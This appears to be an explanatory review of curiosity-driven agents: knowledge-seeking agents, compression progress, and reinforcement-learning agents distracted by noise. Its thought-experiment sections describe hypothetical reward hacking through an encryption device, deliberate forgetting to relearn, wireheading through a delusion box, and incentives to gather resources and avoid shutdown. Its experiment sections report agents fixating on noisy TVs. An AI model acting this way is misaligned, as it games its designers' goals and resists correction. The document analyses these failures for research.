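In all three systems, the more steps had passed since the last progress, the closer the average remaining progress was to zero. Recent progress was an especially good sign of further progress under the algorithmic prior. The speed prior gave less pessimistic predictions than in the theory, because running times can differ less under a limit of 100,000 steps. In Rule 110 its predictions were close to those of the algorithmic prior, since no program there finishes very quickly.

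These tests confirm the trend in ordinary running time, but programs this short leave little room for a long series of discoveries. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that weather, living organisms and objects such as the Mandelbrot set are different, because each regularity found in them reveals new puzzles. If so, a long record of steady progress should predict future progress better than the date of the last success does. They have not found a prior that captures this. Their rule may therefore be least reliable in the natural sciences, which provide the grandest examples of Schmidhuber's theory.

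### Agents that seek knowledge

A learner with an explicit set of hypotheses can also forecast its progress by working out, before it acts, how much each observation would change its beliefs, then averaging those changes over the possible observations.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that needs no teacher or external reward and tries only to explore its world as well as possible. Like AIXI, it considers all computable worlds and gives more weight to those with short programs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call it entropy-seeking because it chooses the actions whose outcomes it finds hardest to predict. This works in a deterministic world, where each hypothesis allows only one outcome. The agent is then uncertain only where its hypotheses disagree, and the observation eliminates the wrong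 ones. Orseau proved that, for certain planning horizons, the value of the agent's policy converges to the best possible value. In a world with chance events, however, the agent has the noisy-TV problem.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, solved this problem by having the agent maximize expected information gain. For a single observation O and an unknown hypothesis Θ, this is

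expected gain = H(O) − H(O | Θ)

H(O) is the agent's current uncertainty about the observation, in bits. H(O | Θ) is the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. If the agent knows that a coin is fair, both terms equal 1 bit, so the expected gain is zero. Bayes' rule gives the same result. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the ratio of the probability that hypothesis gave the outcome to the outcome's overall probability. For a coin known to be fair, this ratio is ½ ÷ ½ = 1, so neither heads nor tails changes the agent's beliefs.

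If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, its first toss is as unpredictable as a fair coin's, but knowing the type of coin would remove all the uncertainty. The first toss therefore gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information about the coin, and later tosses give none. If the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the first toss gives 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. If every bias is equally likely, the first toss gives 0.28 bits on average and the thousandth about 0.0007. An entropy-seeking agent values the first toss of a known fair coin as highly as that of a coin with two equal sides, while an information-seeking agent values only the toss of the coin with two equal sides.

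Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent does not count noise as information. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which AIXI generally fails to do. It avoids inescapable traps, which would cut it off from everything else it could learn. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau contrasted this with an agent designed only to predict well, which might jump into a trap on purpose because its observations there would always be the same. He also expected the new agent to spend less time fixed on one source of information than its predecessor, and to return to the rest of the world now and then.

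Orseau told MIRI that a knowledge-seeking agent has no conflict between exploring and exploiting what it knows, since exploration is its goal. An agent that also seeks rewards has to divide its time between the two. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores when the information it can expect to gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, and otherwise collects reward. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent whose probability of exploring is proportional to the expected information gain, so it falls to zero as the expected gain does.

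### The cost of planning ahead

The most informative next action isn't always the best one, because an agent may have to walk down a dull corridor to reach a library. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out how to plan for this. Let g(a | h) be the expected information gain from action a after history h, and let τ be the number of actions the agent has left, including a. The value of a is

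q_τ(h, a) = g(a | h) + average over o of max over a′ of q_(τ−1)(hao, a′)

Here o is the observation that follows a, and hao is the history with both added. The formula adds what the agent expects to learn now to what it can expect to learn afterward. Sun and colleagues proved that an agent that always picks the action with the highest value maximizes its expected information gain over a fixed lifespan.

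The computation needed to plan τ steps ahead grows as (number of actions × number of observations)^τ. With ten of each, planning ten steps ahead takes about 10^20 evaluations, or more than 3,000 years at a billion per second. Sun and colleagues found a method that needs less computation in worlds with a finite number of states, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent treats its present expected gains as fixed rewards, makes a plan, takes one step and plans again. The error shrinks with the square of the number of times the agent has tried its least familiar action. If every state remains reachable, the approximation eventually becomes as accurate as one likes, but the guarantee is weakest at first, when the agent has the most to learn.

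Information gains also add up differently from compression progress. An agent that goes from 50% to 90% confidence in a hypothesis gains 0.53 bits. If new evidence takes it back to 50%, it gains another 0.74 bits, even though its confidence has not changed overall. Compression progress on a fixed history would sum to zero over the same two changes. Sun and colleagues showed that information gains do add up correctly on average, judged by the agent's own beliefs when it plans ahead, so an agent cannot expect to gain extra bits by changing its mind back and forth.

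An unlimited lifespan causes a further problem because the total information gained can be infinite. Even a single coin of unknown bias provides unlimited information, though ever more slowly. Giving less weight to later gains usually makes the total finite, but Sun and colleagues constructed a world with ever richer slot machines where the total is still infinite. In such a world, "maximize information" does not define a best policy. Anyone who proposes knowledge as the goal of an immortal machine would have to add a rule for comparing infinite totals.

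### Structure that a limited observer can learn

The Bayesian agents above draw every conclusion from their data immediately, so they gain nothing from further computation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber do limit computation, but K^r(x) counts only the time needed to run a program, not the time needed to find it. This omission matters for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin tosses. The string has a short, fast program, consisting of the generator and the seed, so its curve drops early and steeply. Yet an observer without the seed has no feasible way to find that program.

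Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define learnable structure in a way that avoids this. They consider a whole distribution of data X and every program P that can assign probabilities to such data within a time limit T. They then choose the program that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The length of the chosen program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. Because P must work for the whole distribution, it cannot contain the seed of one particular string.

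Finzi and colleagues proved that n bits from a pseudorandom generator have almost n bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time. Such data are as boring to this observer as real noise. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, though modern cryptography relies on them. Under the same kind of assumption, Finzi and colleagues proved that the epiplexity of some data grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of the data's length. This is far slower than the growth they observe in some natural data.

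A limited observer can also gain structure from computation alone. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman play using only the rules and games against itself. A short program can describe those rules and the training method, so the trained network contains almost no information by Kolmogorov's measure. Its epiplexity can still be high, because an observer without the time to repeat the training can't derive the network from that short program. This partly answers the objection that an ideal compressor has nothing left to learn, since no physical machine is an ideal compressor.

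An agent must still learn from data before it can judge the data's epiplexity. To estimate it, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network and record how many bits are needed to encode each new piece of data before the network learns from it. They then add up how far each of these numbers exceeds the final level. For noise, the curve is flat and the total is near zero. The curve declines briefly for a simple pattern and for longer when the structure is rich. Because the estimate requires a training run, an agent could use it as a forecast only by training on a sample or with a smaller model. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity counts structure whether or not it helps with any particular task.

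### Assumptions about computation, hypotheses and priors

No computer can run the optimal knowledge-seeking agents. Leike and Hutter showed that a program can approach a nearly optimal policy by repeatedly revising its answer until the answer stops changing, but in general nobody can tell when it has reached that point. The theorems therefore set a standard for practical methods but do not predict how a neural network will behave.

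These results also require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose an agent considers only coins with a fixed bias, but the coin it observes alternates strictly between heads and tails. The agent becomes ever more certain that the coin is fair, its expected information gain approaches zero, and it moves on without learning the simple pattern. Considering all computable worlds avoids this mistake but requires unlimited computation. This approach still leaves out the agent itself, which in reality is part of the world and runs on hardware that the world can change. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines how AIXI fails under such conditions.

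The prior affects what counts as knowledge. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, lists as one of their advantages that knowledge is objective once the designer has chosen a set of hypotheses and a prior. Leike and Hutter give an example of how much such choices can matter. An agent has two equally likely hypotheses and two actions. The first action would show which hypothesis is true, but under both hypotheses the world ends 90% of the time before the agent sees anything. The second action ends the world half the time and otherwise always gives the same observation. An entropy-seeking agent whose probabilities leave out the end of the world scores the first action at 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it picks the one that teaches it nothing. Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one corrects the mistake.

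All these agents seek knowledge because their designers gave them that goal. They receive one bit of reward for settling a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, whether it concerns a cure for a disease or the color of a pebble. The proofs don't depend on whether anyone cares about the answer.

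## Thought experiments about an agent that maximizes compression progress

Suppose a very capable agent's only goal is compression progress, and it can build machines as well as observe the world. Schmidhuber expects such an agent to do science and make art, because both uncover regularities it didn't already know. His critics have asked whether some other activity would produce more compression progress.

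### The encryption device

Yudkowsky raised this question after Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In a 2016 Stanford lecture, which appeared in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he recalled telling Schmidhuber that the agent would gain most from a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, the stream would be highly regular and the device would generate its keys at random. The randomness matters because an agent that chose the key itself could decode the stream from the start.

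Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a random 256-bit key and shows the agent the result. Without the key, the agent can't tell this stream from coin tosses, so it stores all million bits. The device then displays the key, and the agent replaces the stored bits with a short description of them as a million ones encrypted with this cipher and this key. If it takes 5,000 bits to describe the cipher, the agent's reward is nearly 995,000 bits. Every later key brings a reward of about 999,700 bits, because the agent already has the description of the cipher. The device can go on choosing new keys indefinitely.

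No other activity could earn the agent much more. Its total reward is the size of its observations in bits when they arrive minus their size after final compression, so the capacity of its senses sets an upper limit. At 100,000 bits per second, Schmidhuber's figure for a human life, 360 million bits arrive in an hour. If the device fills the agent's senses with an encrypted string of 1s and changes the key every hour, fewer than 300 bits remain after compression, and the agent's reward is within one part in a million of the limit. A scientist can't come close to this, because much of what a scientist sees is already predictable and much of the rest is detail that no known law can compress, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

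Schmidhuber's case for curiosity assumes that a better explanation of the past helps to predict the future. The device violates this assumption because each key explains the past hour's data but doesn't help to predict the next hour's. The thought experiment requires a compressor that can use the key, for instance by writing a decryption program. A neural network that learns through many small adjustments would probably gain nothing from seeing a 256-bit key once.

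Both accounts of the exchange come from Yudkowsky's side, and neither includes an answer from Schmidhuber. Live coverage of the summit in The New Atlantis' *Gregory Benford on living longer* (2009) confirms that Schmidhuber spoke on compression progress. The title of his talk presented it as an explanation of curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humor, but did not mention morality. In his writing from the same period, Schmidhuber claimed less than Yudkowsky attributes to him. He wrote in 2008 that the real goal of many cognitive systems is to solve problems set from outside, not just to satisfy their curiosity.

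Two years after the summit, a contributor to the forum LessWrong asked Schmidhuber whether researchers should first work out how to make AI provably friendly. In his reply, published in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011), he did not offer compression progress as a safe goal. He expected users to give self-improving AIs many different goals, often in conflict with human ones, and thought that the survivors would define in hindsight which values were good. On that view, one designer could not ensure that AIs in general were friendly, even by choosing a good goal.

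### The unforeseen maximum

Yudkowsky uses the encryption device to illustrate a general mistake. A designer wants good outcomes, measured by V, but gives the AI a simpler goal, U. The designer considers a set of policies Π_N and the AI considers a larger set Π_M. E[U | π] is the amount of U to expect if the AI follows policy π. The designer has overlooked an unforeseen maximum if

π₁ = the policy in Π_N with the highest E[U | π]

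π₀ = the policy in Π_M with the highest E[U | π]

E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]

The last line means that π₀ leads to far less of what the designer wants than π₁. Here U is compression progress, π₁ is doing art and science, and π₀ is building the encryption device. Schmidhuber may have been right that art and science produce the most compression progress among the policies he considered. *Unforeseen maximum* suggests that people overlook policies like π₀ because they look for ways to achieve a goal that also appeal to them for other reasons, and a machine that encrypts ones doesn't.

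This schema describes a mistake, but to show that a given goal leads to one, a critic still has to find a π₀ that the AI could carry out and that beats π₁. For compression progress, the encryption device meets this requirement, at least if the agent has a strong enough compressor and can build or buy the hardware.

Testing may not reveal the problem. A young agent that cannot build machines has only harmless ways to earn its reward, so the designer can infer little from its good behavior about what it will do with more options. Yudkowsky compares this inference to drawing balls from one barrel to learn what is in another.

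Banning the device may not help much either, because the next-best policy is often a close variant that the ban doesn't cover. Suppose the designer scores the old and new compressors only on observations that arrive after the agent has learned something. The agent would then earn nothing for a key that helps compress only past observations. But the device could display each key halfway through and keep using it for another half hour. The old compressor would need 180 million bits for that half hour and the new one almost none, so the agent would still earn a huge reward.

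### Pseudorandom seeds and the cost of computation

Steve Rayhawk made a closely related objection in 2009. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) reports it and works out when it applies. The agent sees 2ⁿ bits that a pseudorandom generator has produced from an unknown seed of n bits. It finds no pattern, so it stores them all. Then it looks up the seed and replaces the sequence with the seed and the generator's code, which has a fixed length. With n = 20, the sequence shrinks from 1,048,576 bits to 20 bits plus the code, and the saving grows without limit as n increases. Even a generator that doubled its seed from 1,000 bits to 2,000 would save the agent about 1,000 bits per seed. Looks remarks that most people would find such progress very uninteresting.

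The size of the reward depends on how the agent counts running time. If running time doesn't count, the agent doesn't need to be shown the seed. It can store roughly the first 20 bits of the sequence and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them. This description is about as short as one containing the seed, so looking up the seed doesn't make the description any shorter.

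Now suppose the agent adds log₂ of the running time to the length of the program, as in one of Schmidhuber's variants. Testing 2²⁰ seeds against 20 bits each takes about 20 × 2²⁰ steps, which adds 24.3 bits to the 20 stored ones. With the seed, the agent needs about 2²⁰ steps to print the sequence, which adds 20 bits to the 20 bits of the seed. The total falls from 44.3 to 40 bits, so the agent gains 4.3 bits, or log₂ n, from the seed.

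A 20-bit seed is easy to find, because a computer that can read a million bits can also try all of the roughly one million possible seeds. Ciphers commonly use keys of 128 or 256 bits. The table compares Rayhawk's example with a 256-bit seed that produces a million bits, not counting the fixed length of the generator.

| Situation | Reward for seeing a 20-bit seed | Reward for seeing a 256-bit seed |
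|---|---|---|
| Time is free | about 0 bits | about 0 bits |
| Logarithmic charge, and the agent can try every seed | about 4 bits | about 244 bits |
| Logarithmic charge, and the agent cannot try every seed | about 1,050,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |

For the longer seed, the bottom row is the realistic one. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ seeds would take more than 10⁵¹ years, even at a billion billion seeds per second. A short program that searches for the seed exists, but no physical agent could finish running it, so the agent has to store the million bits until it sees the seed. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That refutation does not make such seeds easy to find, because it shows only that the logic problem 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time, which can still be far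 too long.

Looks concludes that the problem disappears for agents that ignore running time, but adds that Schmidhuber designed his principle for agents with too little computing power to search through seeds. Only an agent with limited computing power can experience compression progress, and the same limits let the device keep surprising it. Looks thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussing the matter, so Schmidhuber knew of the objection in some form by 2010.

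A larger penalty for computation time could remove the agent's reward for decrypting the stream. Decryption takes several steps for each bit, so with a penalty of one bit per step, decoding the stream would score worse than storing it. But the agent would then also lose its reward for most scientific laws, because predicting something like an eclipse from the law of gravity takes many steps of calculation.

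### Forgetting in order to relearn

An agent that has run out of things to learn might forget something and collect the reward for learning it again. On fixed data, the agent gains nothing from this because its rewards have a finite sum, unless the designer rewards improvements in compression and ignores losses.

Discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards, does not by itself make forgetting worthwhile. If rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay, an agent that forgets a rule worth 400 bits loses 400 now and regains only 360 by relearning the rule at the next step. Forgetting becomes worthwhile if the penalty for it arrives late enough, which could happen in designs where the compressor runs in the background and its results arrive after a delay. If the agent gains 400 bits for relearning now and the penalty arrives ten steps later, the penalty counts as only about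 140 bits, so the agent comes out about 260 bits ahead.

New observations create a larger loophole, even if the designer immediately subtracts every loss of compression from the reward. Suppose the agent has compressed a 1,000-bit stream to 120 bits, and another 1,000 bits with the same pattern are about to arrive. If it remembers the pattern, it predicts the new bits and gets no reward. If it forgets the pattern first, it loses 880 bits of reward, then stores all 2,000 bits uncompressed. When it relearns the pattern, the code shrinks from 2,000 bits to about 120, for a reward of 1,880 and a net gain of 1,000 from forgetting.

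The formula allows this because it does not penalize the agent for the bits that a new observation adds to the history. An agent therefore earns the most reward if it learns the pattern in data only after the data arrive. A designer could close the loophole by keeping a copy of the best compressor so far and rewarding only improvements on that copy. The agent would still earn reward from the encryption device, because no earlier compressor contains the new key.

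Whether an agent could forget on purpose depends on its design. Schmidhuber's agents keep their whole history, and the part that chooses actions can observe the compressor but cannot edit it directly. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. They describe an environment that repeatedly cuts off the latest part of an agent's memory and alters the last remaining entry. The agent never notices, because everything it still remembers doing is what it would have done. Such an agent could relearn the same facts many times with no record of having known them. Orseau and Ring do not discuss agents that erase their own memory for reward, but an agent that can act on its own hardware could do so.

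### Agents that alter their own inputs

An agent could change what it sees instead of changing its memory. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent can give the box a program that turns the true observation into any other. Ring and Orseau ask what four kinds of ideal agent would do with the box, and give informal arguments and some proofs.

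A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one but does not use it. Using the box is worth more than P. Ignoring it is worth less than 1 − P(1 − r̄), even if the agent would get the maximum in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

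P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations can program the box to display the observations that count as success. An agent that wants to predict correctly can make the box show the same image forever. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from images it has programmed itself and because the box hides the world it wants to learn about. Orseau explained to MIRI that an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, since it already knows what it would put there. He thought seeking knowledge might be the only nontrivial goal that an agent cannot fake. He also granted that one might well call the 2011 agent's attraction to noise a form of self-delusion.

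Ring and Orseau did not examine an agent that maximizes compression progress. Such an agent would soon gain nothing from a constant image, and it would gain nothing from any other sequence it could already predict. But an agent with limited computing power could hide things from itself by installing a filter that takes a key from a random source, shows the agent an encrypted string of 1s instead of the world, and displays the key an hour later. The agent would know exactly how the filter works but couldn't predict its output. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent could work out the key from the first few hundred bits, and the version designed for worlds with chance events would eventually value random keys no more than coin tosses. Orseau's argument therefore doesn't apply to Schmidhuber's agent.

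The agent could also tamper with the stored number that measures its progress. If its actions can change this number, it is in the same position as the reinforcement-learning agent with the box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes preventing this by defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the environment instead of its raw inputs, and notes that the model must be accurate. The proposal suits goals such as curing patients better than it suits compression progress, because compression progress is a fact about the agent's own compressor.

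Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because losing its code is the only remaining threat to its reward. An agent with an encryption device would have a similar incentive to survive. Once the device was running, the agent would care about the outside world mainly as a source of danger and materials, and it could raise the limit on its reward by adding sensors. Yudkowsky argued in the lecture published by MIRI that agents with very different goals would all acquire resources and avoid being shut off.

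### Replies to the objections

Looks proposes to weight the data by importance. The agent would earn nothing for compressing a pseudorandom sequence but would be rewarded for learning from books or images of human faces. He calls this "weighted compression progress" and considers it less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical. Under this proposal, compression progress is no longer valuable whatever the data, since the value comes from weights that someone else has to supply.

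Choosing the weights is hard. If they depend on how data look on arrival, an undeciphered script may count as noise, and the agent would have no reason to decipher it. If they depend on what the data turn out to contain, the agent can use a device to encrypt books the agent has already read. Each book looks like noise until the agent sees the key, and then it compresses to a reference to the copy in memory.

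Looks also intends the weights to correct Schmidhuber's account of people. He points to the human interest in faces and personal relations, and argues that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are grounded in bodily experience. His second correction concerns impatience. Standard theory multiplies the value of a reward by a constant factor for each unit of delay, but people and many animals behave more as if a reward r after a delay t were worth r/(1 + t). Someone who discounts this way would take 10 units now over 15 one step later, because the 15 are worth only 7.5 now. Ten steps earlier, the same person would have preferred the 15, which were then worth 1.25, compared with 0.91 for the 10.

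A person with this pattern of preferences may not explore a painting in the order that yields the most compression progress. Looks therefore expects people to prefer experiences that limit how fast they can consume the reward, even if the total reward is smaller. A detective novel that withholds the murderer's name until the last chapter would be an example. He offers no experiment on art to test this hypothesis.

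Another reply is to add rewards for useful tasks, as Schmidhuber's remark about problems set from outside suggests. Curiosity then becomes a means rather than the ultimate goal. The designer must also cap the curiosity bonus. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 point and the agent can complete one per hour, while each bit of progress is worth only a millionth of a point. The encryption device yields 360 million bits an hour, or 360 points, so the agent would neglect its tasks. Capping the bonus at half a point per hour would make the task worth more than the device. But the designer must then specify the tasks well, which is the difficulty that a universal drive for curiosity was supposed to avoid.

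Finally, real agents are not perfect maximizers. A trained agent repeats what earned it rewards during training, and it may never discover a plan as elaborate as building an encryption device, though trained agents have found simpler traps such as a screen of random images. The thought experiments therefore don't predict what today's curious agents will do. But this reply relies on the agent's limitations rather than on its goal being safe, so it weakens as agents get better at planning. A designer could also limit the agent on purpose, for instance by having it stop searching once it finds a policy that earns enough. *Unforeseen maximum* describes such restraint as useful but insufficient on its own, because a policy can score well enough on the stated goal and still achieve little of what the designer wanted. For example, an agent that ran the encryption device for only an hour a day would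 still earn 360 million bits a day.

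## Experiments in which curious agents got stuck on noise

In 1991 Schmidhuber rewarded improvement in prediction instead of prediction error, but several of the best-known curious agents of the late 2010s went back to prediction error because it takes little computation. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) mentioned learning progress as one solution to the noisy-TV problem but knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. They kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent had to predict.

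### Predicting only what the agent affects

Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can model a breeze well enough to predict where each leaf will appear in the image, so an agent rewarded for its errors in predicting pixels will keep watching. The researchers wanted curiosity to respond to things that the agent controls or that can affect it, such as another driver's car, but not to the leaves.

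Their system first turns each image s into a short list of numbers φ(s), called features. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the features to improve this guess, so they need to contain only details that help to identify the action. A forward model then uses the current features and the action to predict the next features, and its error is the reward:

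r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_next) − φ(s_next)‖²

Here φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale. When the agent turns left, the walls shift to the right in its view, so the features have to record the walls. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so the features can omit them.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom, where the agent had to find a vest about 270 steps away. They replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with the inverse model still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels had solved the task without the noise but struggled when the noise was added.

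The agent had no influence on this noise, but it would if one of its actions switched a television to a random channel. The features would then have to record which channel is on, because comparing the images before and after shows whether the agent took that action. The forward model would have to predict the next channel, which is random, so its error would never disappear. The method would not filter out the television, because it removes only what the agent cannot affect, and the agent can change the channel even though it cannot choose the next one.

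Burda and colleagues note that the inverse model's features may also omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. These could include the other driver's car.

### Games without a score and a maze with a television

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues compared several kinds of features in agents whose only reward was curiosity. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Features from a network with random, untrained weights worked surprisingly well, and agents using them outscored random play in 70% of the Atari games, nearly as many as with inverse-model features. The researchers took this as a hint that the games are visually simpler than people think.

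They also hid the end of each game from the agents, because in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. The agents avoided dying anyway, since death returned them to the beginning, which they could already predict. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, every hit makes the remaining pattern more complicated. The agent kept hitting bricks to see new patterns, and this also earned it points. In *Pong*, the agent learned to keep the ball in play instead of winning points. When a curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually grew so long that the software running the game malfunctioned.

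None of these agents got stuck on randomness, so Burda and colleagues built an environment where they expected one to. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal in a nine-room maze. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received one point for reaching the goal. With this reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With curiosity added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

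Average task reward rose far more slowly during training with the television than without it, whether the agents used inverse-model or random features. With a task reward to guide them, however, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, later described the result as an agent that switches channels forever, a stronger claim than Burda and colleagues made. Each learning curve averages only three runs, too few to estimate how often agents learn to reach the goal despite the television.

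Making the agent more patient would not stop it from getting stuck. In the alarm example of Viteri and colleagues, the agent prefers the random display even when later rewards count for almost as much as immediate ones.

### Random network distillation

Two months after the maze experiment, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a bonus that does not depend on predicting the future. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the predictor's error:

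bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor's error measures novelty because it is small on observations like those the predictor was trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. The researchers checked this by training a predictor on many images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

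Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error. Only the first is a good reason to explore.

| Cause of error | When predicting the next observation | In RND |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has seen few similar observations | Present | Present |
| The outcome is random | Present | Removed, because the target always gives the same answer to the same input |
| The model lacks information or is too simple | Present | Removed, because the designer can choose a target that the predictor is able to copy |
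| Training fails to find the best predictor | Present | Present |

Even when the answer an agent must predict is not random, its input can be. The effect is easiest to see with a count-based bonus that Viteri and colleagues analyze, which gives 1/√(N + 1) for an observation the agent has already seen N times. If a display has only four possible labels, each recurs often, and after 9,999 sightings its bonus is down to 0.01. A frame of static practically never recurs, so every frame would receive the full bonus of 1. RND's bonus depends on similarity rather than exact repetition, so RND may learn to treat all static alike, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

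*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested RND in a world where half of the cells show random patterns. When RND received the pixels of those patterns, it failed in the same way as plain prediction error. When it received the agent's state instead, it avoided that failure, because states repeat. But a novelty bonus doesn't measure whether there is anything to learn in a place, and late in training the agent still spent only 52.8% of its time in the predictable half.

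In 2018, RND was best known for its result on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. After training on about two billion frames, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human, 3,700 for the best earlier method and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. To its designers' knowledge, it was the first to beat the human average on this game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In one run, it visited all 24 rooms of the first level and completed the level. Even without task reward, RND agents consistently found more than half of the rooms.

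The bonus was less useful for long plans. The first level has six locked doors and four single-use keys. To finish it, the player must save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors closed, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. The agent rarely found this plan. In *Pitfall!*, another Atari game, it never found a positive reward, whereas the average human scored 6,464.

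The most telling comparison was with an otherwise identical agent that had to predict the next observation. It scored 400 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had made the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random, so that no agent could succeed by memorizing a fixed sequence. Near the boundary between two rooms, the agent therefore could not tell whether one more step would leave it where it was or show it a completely different room. This made the boundary an unintended noisy TV. Similar behavior appeared in *Pitfall!* and in *Private Eye*, a detective game.

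### The noisy room

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly noise distracts an agent with the RND bonus. They compared it with an agent called SGCRL, which receives a goal but no reward or novelty bonus. SGCRL learns features of states by observing which states tend to follow one another, and heads for states whose features resemble the goal's. States on unsuccessful paths gradually lose this resemblance, so the agent goes elsewhere. The RND agent received a reward for reaching the goal, weighted twice as heavily as its curiosity bonus.

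Both agents started in the top-left room of a four-room maze and had to reach the bottom-right corner. In the noisy version, the agent's observation included an extra number, which was drawn at random from 0 to 11 at every step in the bottom-left room and was always zero in the other rooms.

| | RND agent | SGCRL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without noise | 90% | 98% |
| Success rate with noise | about 80% | about 90% |
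| Share of cells visited without noise | 82% | 90% |
| Share of cells visited with noise | 91% | 36% |

Visiting many cells is normally a good sign, but it is a bad one when the maze contains noise. Bastankhah and colleagues counted each combination of position and random number as a separate cell, so the noise increased the number of cells from 121 to 371. The RND agent visited about 338 of them, nearly three times the total without noise. It also spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as the SGCRL agent did, and this continued after it had found the goal.

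The noise wasted much of the RND agent's time but had a modest effect on its success, which fell only slightly more than the SGCRL agent's. Some of the extra time may also reflect the RND agent's general tendency to explore everywhere. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the random number with an extra direction in which the agent could move freely, but which was irrelevant to reaching the goal. The RND agent visited 65% of the 1,331 cells and the SGCRL agent 40%. Nothing in this maze was random, so the RND agent was exploring real territory. Such exploration distracts the agent from the goal, but it is what a curiosity bonus is supposed to encourage.

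### Noise on demand

Hou and colleagues distinguish noise that is present in the environment from noise that the agent triggers with an action. In one test, the agent drives a car in a valley and has an extra control that freezes the car and shows random numbers. An agent with inverse-model features visited 90.9% of the possible combinations of position and speed without this control, but only 12.8% with it. An RND agent's coverage fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. Because the car can't move during the noise, these drops reflect lost driving time as well as any attraction to noise. Still, coverage fell far more for the inverse-model agent, as expected from the remote-control argument.

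*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a similar result in a small grid world, where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. Without the noise, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels visited more states than an agent with no curiosity, but adding the noise made the curious agent visit far fewer states.

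Savinov and colleagues found such behavior by accident. They call it the "couch potato" problem, in which an agent instantly gratifies itself with an action that has unpredictable results and stops exploring. They trained an agent with Pathak's inverse model in DMLab, a set of simulated 3-D mazes, with the standard set of actions, including firing a weapon. The agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. Every shot changed the picture immediately, whereas finding a new room would have taken a long walk.

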